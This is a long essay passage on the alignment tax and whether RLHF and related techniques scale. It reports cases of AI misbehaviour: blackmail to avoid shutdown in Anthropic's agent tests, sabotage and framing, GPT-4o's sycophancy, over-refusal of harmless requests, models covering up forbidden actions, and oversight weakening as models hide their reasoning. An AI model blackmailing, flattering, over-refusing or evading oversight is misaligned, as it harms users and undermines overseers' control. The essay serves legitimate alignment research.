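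On 29 September, however, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

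Safety teams and auditors cost money, so a company that keeps its word will pay something. But for now the accord is only a promise, with no penalties and no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety research from 5% to 25% would cut the risk of catastrophe a good deal if the companies kept the same pace. But they speed up their capability research, so the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the risk to 4%.

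If only one company slows to the jointly agreed pace, with safety spending unchanged, the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what a common limit would achieve. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% is an assumption, and companies in the model lose no income when they take computing power away from customers, so they can speed up more easily than real companies could.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. Developers that broke the rules would face legal enforcement rather than embarrassment over a broken promise. Congress has not passed the bill, so developers face no penalties under it yet. If it passed, American companies would no longer need to fear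 losing this race to one another, but they would still have foreign rivals unless other governments adopted similar bans.

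## How large the cost of alignment is in practice

A rule that makes every developer pay for alignment is easier to accept if the price is low. Researchers have measured the price since 2021, mostly by giving a model the same tests before and after alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the calculation as

alignment tax = capability before alignment − capability after alignment

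Researchers usually measure capability by a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If the score rises after alignment, the alignment tax is negative. Published results range from a loss of 39 points to small gains, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers trained the model.

### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a very mild technique. They wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each task given to the model. On two sets of programming problems, this long prompt made small models perform much worse, presumably by confusing them, but it improved the results of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear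 trend across model sizes, and the formatting of the questions affected scores far more.

Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment techniques might reduce performance more, and RLHF soon did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, covers models of three sizes. RLHF lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on DROP, a test of reading comprehension. OpenAI then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage to help the models retain what they had learned before.

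| Test | Parameters | Before | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.3 billion | 54.9 | 50.7 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag | 6 billion | 67.3 | 64.6 | 69.0 |
| HellaSwag | 175 billion | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| DROP | 1.3 billion | 17.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| DROP | 6 billion | 20.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| DROP | 175 billion | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

On HellaSwag, the repair more than made up for the loss, and the net gain grew with model size from 0.3 to 2.6 points. On DROP, the repair barely helped, and the remaining loss instead grew with model size, from 3 points (17% of the original score) in the smallest model to 12 points (45%) in the largest. Part of the DROP loss may be due to style, because the test measures overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct but chatty reply loses points.

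*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found that RLHF also weakened translation and general question answering. Of the remedies they tried, model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, worked best, though a slight loss remained. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This is too strong, since the largest models of 2021 and 2022 improved on some tests.

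### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training them to do this can undo earlier safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. It gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary chat model it was built from.

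The researchers trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by the same kind of short thought and a flat refusal. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%. Average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.40% to 32.49%, so the tax was

63.40 − 32.49 = 30.91 points

The model lost almost half its accuracy and scored below the original chat model's 40.76%. Of Leike's three taxes, the performance tax was therefore very large, though the development tax was tiny because the safety training took only ten minutes on eight chips.

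A likely reason is that the examples taught the model to stop reasoning after a line or two. Huang and colleagues also tried SafeChain, a set of examples with a long chain of thought before each refusal. The model trained on SafeChain lost only 7.09 points, but it still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

The amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in safety varied widely across models. SafeChain lowered the science score of another 32-billion-parameter model, LIMO, by 8 points, yet LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third model, SafeChain lowered the score by one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results show that it is common, but they tested only two sets of examples and couldn't rule out a better one.

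### Cheaper ways to train for safety

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that unfamiliar wording in safety examples caused much of the damage. These examples usually come from people or another model, so learning them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. The researchers asked the model to restate each example in its own words, but kept the original whenever the new version rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it.

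The experiment used a smaller relative of s1.1-32B with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary training on the flat refusals cut its accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded refusals, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, which recovered 77% of the loss. Rewording two other sets of safety examples recovered 20% and 58%. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains part of the loss, but even after rewording, accuracy was still 9 to 16 points lower with all three sets.

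Another approach is to constrain the training updates. Each step of safety training changes a model's parameters to improve safety, but some of that change may disturb other skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a few hundred general examples to estimate which directions of change matter for those skills, then remove the part of the safety update that lies along them. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, general skills depend only on the second, and the safety update is (3, 4). The method applies (3, 0) instead. This preserves the general skills, at least for small steps, but it shrinks the update from length 5 to length 3, so some of the safety training is lost.

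The model may lose little safety under the constraint. Ordinary two-stage safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 44.8 to 95.5, but lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9. With the constraint, the scores were 97.1 and 64.0. A Llama model of similar size still lost almost 10 points in following instructions with the constraint, compared with 24 without it.

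The constraint also takes extra computation. In one comparison, it lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes (61%), which is still less than the 4 hours 5 minutes needed for the older method of mixing in general data. The developer needs this extra computation only once, during training, and users get a better model afterwards.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, reports the lowest figures. The model trains on mathematics and coding tasks, where a program can check the result, and on harmful requests. A second AI model grades the responses to harmful requests on whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether anything harmful appears, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. The safety rewards are therefore less strictly checkable than those for mathematics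 and coding. When a safety update would hurt reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part of the update.

| Study | Model | Training | Safety score | Accuracy | Tax in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Flat refusals | 39.6 → 99.2 | 63.4 → 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Refusals with long reasoning | 39.6 → 69.2 | 63.4 → 56.3 | 7.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Flat refusals | 38.3 → 99.5 | 57.8 → 18.5 | 39.3 |
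| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Flat refusals, reworded | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 | 9.1 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | Checkable rewards | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 | −1.5 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | Checkable rewards | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 0.7 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B | Checkable rewards | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 | −0.5 |

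Each study used its own tests, so only comparisons within a study are exact. But the drop from about 30 points to almost zero is too large for the choice of tests to explain.

Some losses on individual tests were larger than the near-zero average changes suggest. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, but its average across five tests fell by only 0.7 points, partly because three of the other scores rose slightly. The models were also given extra training in mathematics and coding, which may have masked losses caused by the safety training. A fairer baseline would be a model given the same extra training without the safety training.

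Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is by far the largest model in these studies. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while a combined score for the safety of its reasoning and answers rose from 47 to 78. The loss of 1.3 points is small, but a single knowledge test can't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or coding.

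Accuracy tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. After training with checkable rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 22.3% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.7%. Without special training on such requests, it refused 47.7% of them. These refusals make the model less useful even though its skill at algebra did not decline.

The paper's formula also differs from simple subtraction by counting any gain as a tax of zero. If one model loses 2 points and another gains 2, the average tax is 1 point under this formula and zero under subtraction.

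### Alignment during pretraining

All these methods repair a finished model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the text from which models first learn language. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face a tempting bad option and choose the good one.

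They then described situations to each model and asked which of two actions an AI assistant would take. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model trained on the documents did so 9% of the time. On questions about topics the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

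After both models went through the same chat and safety training, the ordinary model averaged 0.49 on seven capability tests, and the model pretrained with the invented documents averaged 0.45. The second model followed instructions just as well but scored 11 points lower on each of two reasoning tests. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average was 0.47. One version of this approach used a billion extra tokens (pieces of text), about 0.2% of the total, and half of them came from the invented documents.

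Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. That seems fair for the late version, though a loss of 4 points out of 49 is about 8% of the score. Each model took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, which was too much for the researchers to repeat the runs and measure how much scores vary by chance. The study has two advantages over the work on refusals. It compares against a real unaligned baseline, trained without the technique from the start, and it tests for deception and the pursuit of power. But the test is a short multiple-choice quiz, and choosing the right option is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

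### Costs that differ by language

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured the alignment tax on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Ordinary tests are likely to miss this tax because tasks such as mathematics problems rarely trigger a model's safety training. They compared four open models with edited copies that had largely lost the ability to refuse, and had another AI model judge which reply was more helpful. They measured the tax as the share of comparisons that the edited copy won.

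Outside English, that share was 19.3 percentage points higher for Gemma-3, 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 points higher for Llama-3.3, but 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues write that non-English users "consistently" fare worse, but only two of their four models clearly show this.

On the hardest set of harmless requests, Gemma-3 refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, but refusals explain only part of the gap between languages. Even when both the aligned and unaligned versions answered, the judge often preferred the unaligned one because it gave more practical detail. On everyday requests that don't sound dangerous, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of it comes from how safety training changes the responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

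The paper's explanation for Qwen3 is that its safety training does not take effect in other languages. The paper's own test of harmful requests gives this only limited support, because safety training reduced unsafe answers by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other languages.

On this scale, 50% means that neither version is better. Gemma-3's unaligned copy won about 17% of comparisons in English and about 37% in the other languages. The aligned model was therefore more helpful on average in every language, though the size of its advantage varied. Some of that advantage is probably an artefact, since editing out the refusals also lowered Gemma-3's scores on ordinary tests.

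To avoid this problem, the researchers trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same data except for a quarter of the examples, which were English safety examples for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. Few studies use a baseline this closely matched. In English, the copy without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons, a modest alignment tax. In four other languages it won 41.6% on average, so the tax was negative. The sign of the tax can therefore depend on the user's language.

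### Changing how a model is built or trained

Refusal training doesn't change the model's basic design. Methods that do may offer more protection against a model that hides its aims, but some cost far more. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models trained with nearly all their connections forced to zero. Each unit then affects only a few others, so people can trace how the model performs a simple task. That could eventually help them check what a model is doing instead of trusting its answers.

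The researchers estimated that such a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, costing 100 times as much to run means a delay of about 22 months, and costing 1,000 times as much means about 32 months. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and clarity, but the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of active connections, and leading models are many thousands of times larger than that.

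MONA, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in January 2025, changes how reinforcement learning rewards actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens any early action that leads to a reward later, including a first step towards cheating. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is. So the agent has no incentive to set up a trick whose reward comes several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the setup.

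An agent trained with MONA can't discover a good long-term plan by trial and error if the overseer doesn't see the plan's value. How much ability the agent loses depends on the overseer, so MONA has no single alignment tax. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA avoided this. MONA can therefore collect less reward but produce programs that better do what the user wanted. It remains largely untested on the long tasks for which companies now use AI agents, where the overseer's foresight would matter most.

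### What the scores leave out

Most of these studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only a small part of alignment in Christiano's sense. A model could refuse every request for help with weapons and still cheat on a programming task. The measured tax therefore covers only one kind of good behaviour, and the tax for honesty or for accepting correction could be higher or lower.

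The models are also mostly small and open. Except for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models in the table and their relatives have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers outside the leading companies can't retrain the best closed models or compare them with versions that never had alignment training.

Even for open models, the baseline is often doubtful. Sun, Zhang and colleagues started from chat models that had already been through their developers' own alignment training, so their figures show the loss from additional safety training and omit any loss from the first round. Huang and colleagues compared the model only with its earlier version, so some of the loss may come from further training of any kind. That effect can be large. Reasoning training unrelated to safety halved the score of Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on one broad knowledge test, from 57.4 to 28.7.

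A small alignment tax is hard to detect on a test with few questions. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that several of these papers use, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The science test has 198 questions, which gives a score of 50% a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The one-point loss that Huang and colleagues found in their third model amounts to two questions. Anthropic's automatic check for lost capability had the same weakness.

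Such uncertainty often goes unreported. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 popular benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models well. If a model scores 98% on an easy test before and after safety training, the training may still have damaged skills that only harder questions would test.

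### Whether the tax falls with scale

Christiano's strict standard requires alignment's share of total resources to shrink as AI grows, but few of these studies compare the same method across several model sizes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did so for three Qwen models, using supervised training, in which a model copies good answers, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse ones. The table shows how many points each model lost in following instructions, both in total and for every 10 points it gained on a test of refusing harmful requests.

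| Parameters | Supervised: points lost | Per 10 points of safety | Preference: points lost | Per 10 points of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The cost of alignment relative to the safety gained rose with model size for supervised training and fell for preference training. Results from three model sizes and one test can't establish either trend, but together with the InstructGPT figures, they make it hard to defend a general claim that alignment costs less for larger models.

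More hopefully, the number of training examples needed may grow much more slowly than the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 examples for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15,000 for their 671-billion-parameter model, a 15-fold increase in examples for a roughly 450-fold increase in parameters. Xie and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples could teach a model to refuse. If a developer can reuse nearly the same data for every model, preparing it will take up a shrinking share of the budget, whereas a performance tax doesn't shrink in this way.

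A proper test of Christiano's condition would apply one technique to models whose training budgets span at least a thousandfold range. At each budget, researchers would train an aligned and an unaligned version several times, with equal amounts of other training. They would tune the technique until every aligned model was equally safe, then add up the cost of development and the performance tax, measured in extra computing power as Leike proposed.

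The condition would hold over that range if alignment took 20% of the smallest budget and 10% of the largest. It would fail if the share stayed at 20%, even with the same benchmark scores. The test would also have to include dangers that grow with capability, such as deceiving an overseer. Otherwise, it would show only that solving an easy safety problem still takes a small share of the budget at larger scales.

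At the scale Tice and colleagues used, the six training runs for such a test would take about 120,000 chip-hours and cover only one model size. Companies that already train models of many sizes could run the test most easily, by keeping a version of each model without alignment training and publishing how it compares with the aligned version.

### How the five positions can use these results

The safety tax fell quickly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants fully competitive techniques. In 2025, training a reasoning model on flat refusals halved its accuracy, but in 2026 a better method barely changed the average score. This suggests that much of the early tax came from crude training rather than from safety itself. It also supports Christiano's habit of treating a high tax as a research problem instead of accepting it.

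The low alignment tax on refusal training is weak evidence that a technique can be both competitive and scalable, because the methods with a low tax may not scale. They all rely on a person or model being able to recognise a bad answer, and Christiano expects that ability to fail as AI becomes more capable. Sparse networks and MONA are more relevant to that danger, but sparse networks have a very high tax, and MONA's tax depends on the overseer's foresight.

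To those who accept a limited loss of competitiveness, a drop of one or two points seems acceptable, but the refusals of harmless requests may not be. A company whose model refuses a fifth of harmless requests on sensitive subjects could lose many of the users who make them. Buyers in Vietnam and the United States could also reach different conclusions about the same model.

In his plan for automated alignment research, Leike thought a research system might be acceptable even if it were 100 times as expensive. A factor of 100 is the lower end of OpenAI's estimate for sparse networks. If people could make sparse networks capable enough to do research, cost alone might not rule them out.

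These measurements barely test Yudkowsky's estimate of 50% more development time. He was describing a project that must not fail even once, with independent checks on everything the system does, and none of these researchers worked under such conditions. We can infer little about how long that project would take from a ten-minute training run that stops a small model from answering harmful questions.

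Supporters of regulation can argue that it would be useful even if alignment did not lower benchmark scores. An honest AI sales agent might match a deceptive one on every test of mathematics, coding and knowledge, but its owner would still lose sales.

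## Whether wide adoption shows that a technique scales

Every leading AI company trains its models with some form of RLHF. This wide adoption is direct evidence that RLHF is competitive, but it does not show that RLHF will keep working as models become far more capable. Companies choose techniques that cost little and improve the product they are about to sell, and they would soon abandon one that slowed their models down or gave poor results. Their sales this year do not depend on whether the technique would also work on the models of 2035.

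### What adoption can tell us

Suppose someone thinks a technique has a 30% chance of being scalable, and then learns that a leading developer has adopted it. Let *a* be the probability that the developer would adopt a scalable technique, and *b* the probability that it would adopt an unscalable one. By Bayes' rule,

chance that the technique scales = 0.3 × *a* / (0.3 × *a* + 0.7 × *b*)

If the developer ignores scaling, *a* and *b* are equal and the chance that an adopted technique scales is still 30%. If it also tries techniques on larger models before choosing, it might adopt 60% of the scalable ones and 40% of the others. The chance then rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 39%.

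| How the developer chooses | Adopts if scalable | Adopts if not | Chance that an adopted technique scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores scaling | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Also tests larger models | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Rejects safeguards that today's models don't need | 40% | 60% | 22% |

In the last row, adoption is a bad sign. A safeguard against an AI that can fool its overseers adds expense now without improving anything customers can see, so a developer that cuts unnecessary costs will tend to drop it.

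Adoption by the whole industry may be little stronger as evidence than adoption by one company, because AI companies read the same papers, hire each other's researchers and compete for the same customers. If five developers each tested larger models and decided independently, the chance that the technique scales would rise from 30% to 76%. If four of them simply copied the first, it would rise only to 39%, the same as if one company had adopted the technique.

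### Why companies adopted RLHF

RLHF spread because it made language models much more useful at a modest cost. In OpenAI's InstructGPT study, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. For a company selling an AI assistant, that improvement easily outweighed the lower scores on some benchmarks.

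By 2023, RLHF was a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* (2023). The paper surveys the method's flaws, and evidently treats wide adoption as compatible with serious ones. It argues that developers need several layers of protection and proposes that they disclose more about their RLHF systems so that outsiders can audit them.

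Christiano, who worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, never expected the simple version of it to be enough. He thought it would run into difficulties and might become completely unworkable, because people have trouble evaluating the consequences of an AI's actions. An AI might also behave well in training and then turn on people too quickly for them to correct it. Neither problem would have affected someone using a chatbot in 2022, who could read its answers and stop using it.

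### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had made several changes to GPT-4o's training, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

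The checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In this case, users' approval helped cause the fault and then hide it. A model trained partly to please people will do well in a trial that measures whether people are pleased. The industry's preference for RLHF could mislead in the same way, because companies judge the technique partly by how much customers like the result.

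The episode is weaker evidence about scaling. The faulty model was a new version of GPT-4o, not a far more capable successor, and the immediate cause was badly balanced rewards. OpenAI could fix the problem quickly and promise tests for sycophancy because anyone can recognise flattery once they are looking for it. If an update had made the model slightly worse at warning scientists about errors in research they couldn't follow, probably no one would have noticed within three days.

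### How far alignment training carries over

RLHF also had problems when companies began to use their models as agents, which operate software and act with little supervision. Anthropic tests agents by giving them a goal in a fictional company, along with an unethical way to achieve it. In the best-known scenario, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

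In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but misbehaviour fell as reinforcement learning continued, which suggested otherwise. They concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of the Claude 4 models' alignment training had used ordinary conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools. This had been sufficient while people mostly used Claude for chat. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that go wrong. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

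The researchers tried the obvious fix, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
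| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and reasons for it | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looks nothing like the tests. In each example, a user describes a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model helps them think it through. The quality of the answers mattered, since misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

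A company that looked only at the three tests would see no difference between the last two rows. In a broader audit of other situations, the model trained on advice did best, while training on scenarios like the tests brought no improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than its successor Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

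In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before alignment training. Identical alignment training could then give two models different values, depending on which principles the documents described. This is another reason not to judge an alignment technique by its name. Its good record may depend partly on earlier stages of training, which developers change with almost every new model.

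In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The companies that made these systems all use the standard methods, so adoption doesn't guarantee good behaviour even at current capability levels.

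A technique that works in every situation where a model is used today could still fail on a model ten times as capable. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized versions of Claude, and they acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale. Carrying over to new situations still matters for scaling, because a much more capable model will be given new kinds of work, as Claude was when it became an agent, and training that covers only familiar cases will leave new gaps.

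### What repeated success shows

Developers have used RLHF for almost five years, on models that became vastly more capable during that time. This is better evidence than popularity, because each new generation gave the technique a chance to fail. Suppose an unscalable technique has a 20% chance of failing visibly in each generation and a scalable one never fails. If the technique gets through five generations, the chance that it scales rises from 30% to

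0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁵) = 57%

The record includes failures, but developers have fixed many of them without much difficulty. Misbehaviour scores for Anthropic's models fell during 2025 even as reinforcement learning grew, and *Alignment is not solved* reports that OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means little because Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but Anthropic stopped this training with Opus 4.5 and the scores stayed perfect.

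It is less clear that this record comes from a single technique. Teaching Claude to give ethical advice, instead of training it on the test, was arguably the kind of later insight that Christiano didn't want to rely on, although it was a small one and Anthropic found it within months. If future repairs are as easy, a developer may not care whether RLHF is scalable in the strict sense, but the successes so far won't help if a repair takes five years.

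The more serious objection is that the record covers only models whose work people can still check. Leike makes this point when he says that alignment is on "easy mode". In the example above, the chance that the technique scales rises to 57% only because an unscalable technique would probably have failed already. If an unscalable technique instead fails only once people can no longer judge the model's work, it is as certain to pass all five generations as a scalable one, and the chance stays at 30%.

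Falling misbehaviour scores have the same weakness. In *Returning to ARC*, published this year, Christiano describes how developers train their models in situations built to penalise bad behaviour. A model may learn to behave well or to avoid being penalised, and either would lower its misbehaviour scores. He adds that today's models often cheat openly to finish a task, and that a model with ambitious goals of its own might look better than they do because it would want people to trust it and use it widely.

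Developers are also becoming less able to find out why a model acted as it did by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which could make up for some of the loss.

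In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. One critic replied that each aligned model can help align a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but expected the gap between successive models to grow because capabilities improve exponentially. Another participant pointed out that progress had been roughly linear on scales such as Epoch AI's index, so the gap was not obviously growing. The argument depends on how hard it is for one model to oversee the next, which neither measure of capabilities captures directly.

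### Christiano's estimate

Christiano is more optimistic about existing methods than his strict standard might suggest. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that they will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down", he means that people can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By that definition, a method that leaves a model lying to its users every day has not broken down, as long as people remain in control.

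He also distinguishes what a method can do from how well developers will use it. He thinks it fairly likely that AI takes over because developers apply existing methods badly, even though those methods could have worked in principle. He thinks current models fall far short of what these methods could achieve with more effort. Someone who accepts this should worry less about whether RLHF scales and more about whether companies will apply it carefully enough.

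A critic commenting on the post found even this too generous, arguing that most work called alignment consists of more reinforcement learning and manual adjustments to rewards, and that it already fails to make current models do what people intend. The critic also had the impression that the recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly the same rate in every company's models, although the companies differ greatly in their approach to alignment and their investment in it. The critic gave no figures to support this impression, but if careful figures confirmed it, the techniques would deserve less credit for good behaviour than their wide use suggests.

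### Tests that an unscalable technique would fail

A test is informative only if scalable and unscalable techniques tend to get different results. If a scalable technique would pass 90% of the time and an unscalable one 30%, a pass raises the probability that a technique is scalable from a prior of 30% to 56%. One such pass is stronger evidence than adoption by a developer who chooses scalable techniques 60% of the time and unscalable ones 40%.

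The simplest test of whether a technique scales is to apply it to models of different sizes, as Chen and colleagues did over a short range. The test would be more convincing if researchers measured the trend on small models, published a prediction for a large one, and didn't change the technique until they had the result. Otherwise they can adjust the technique until it works, as developers do with each new model, and the result shows only that it could be made to work.

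Size alone doesn't reproduce the situation that worries Christiano, in which the model knows more than the people who judge it. Researchers can imitate that situation by giving a model a weaker overseer. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts then check how well they did. Wen and colleagues used a small language model to oversee a larger one. In both cases, someone outside the experiment knows the right answers, so researchers can see when an oversight method fails.

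Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes a similar test for hidden aims. Researchers train a flaw into a model, and an AI agent tries to find it without being told what it is. The share of flaws that such agents find would measure the field's progress, and researchers could repeat the test whenever they had a new tool. The models take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3.

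Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that the planted flaws may not resemble the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often expose them by provoking them in enough ways. Greenblatt doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach because he thinks a bad measure is worse than none and that important scientific advances rarely improve a number chosen beforehand. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought this one could be good. Even if Ngo is right about how to find new ideas, developers still need some way to tell whether the technique they already use is about to fail.

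### Measuring oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap between overseer and model widens. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or restrain the other, the Houdini. They rated each model separately in the two roles with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*,

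chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

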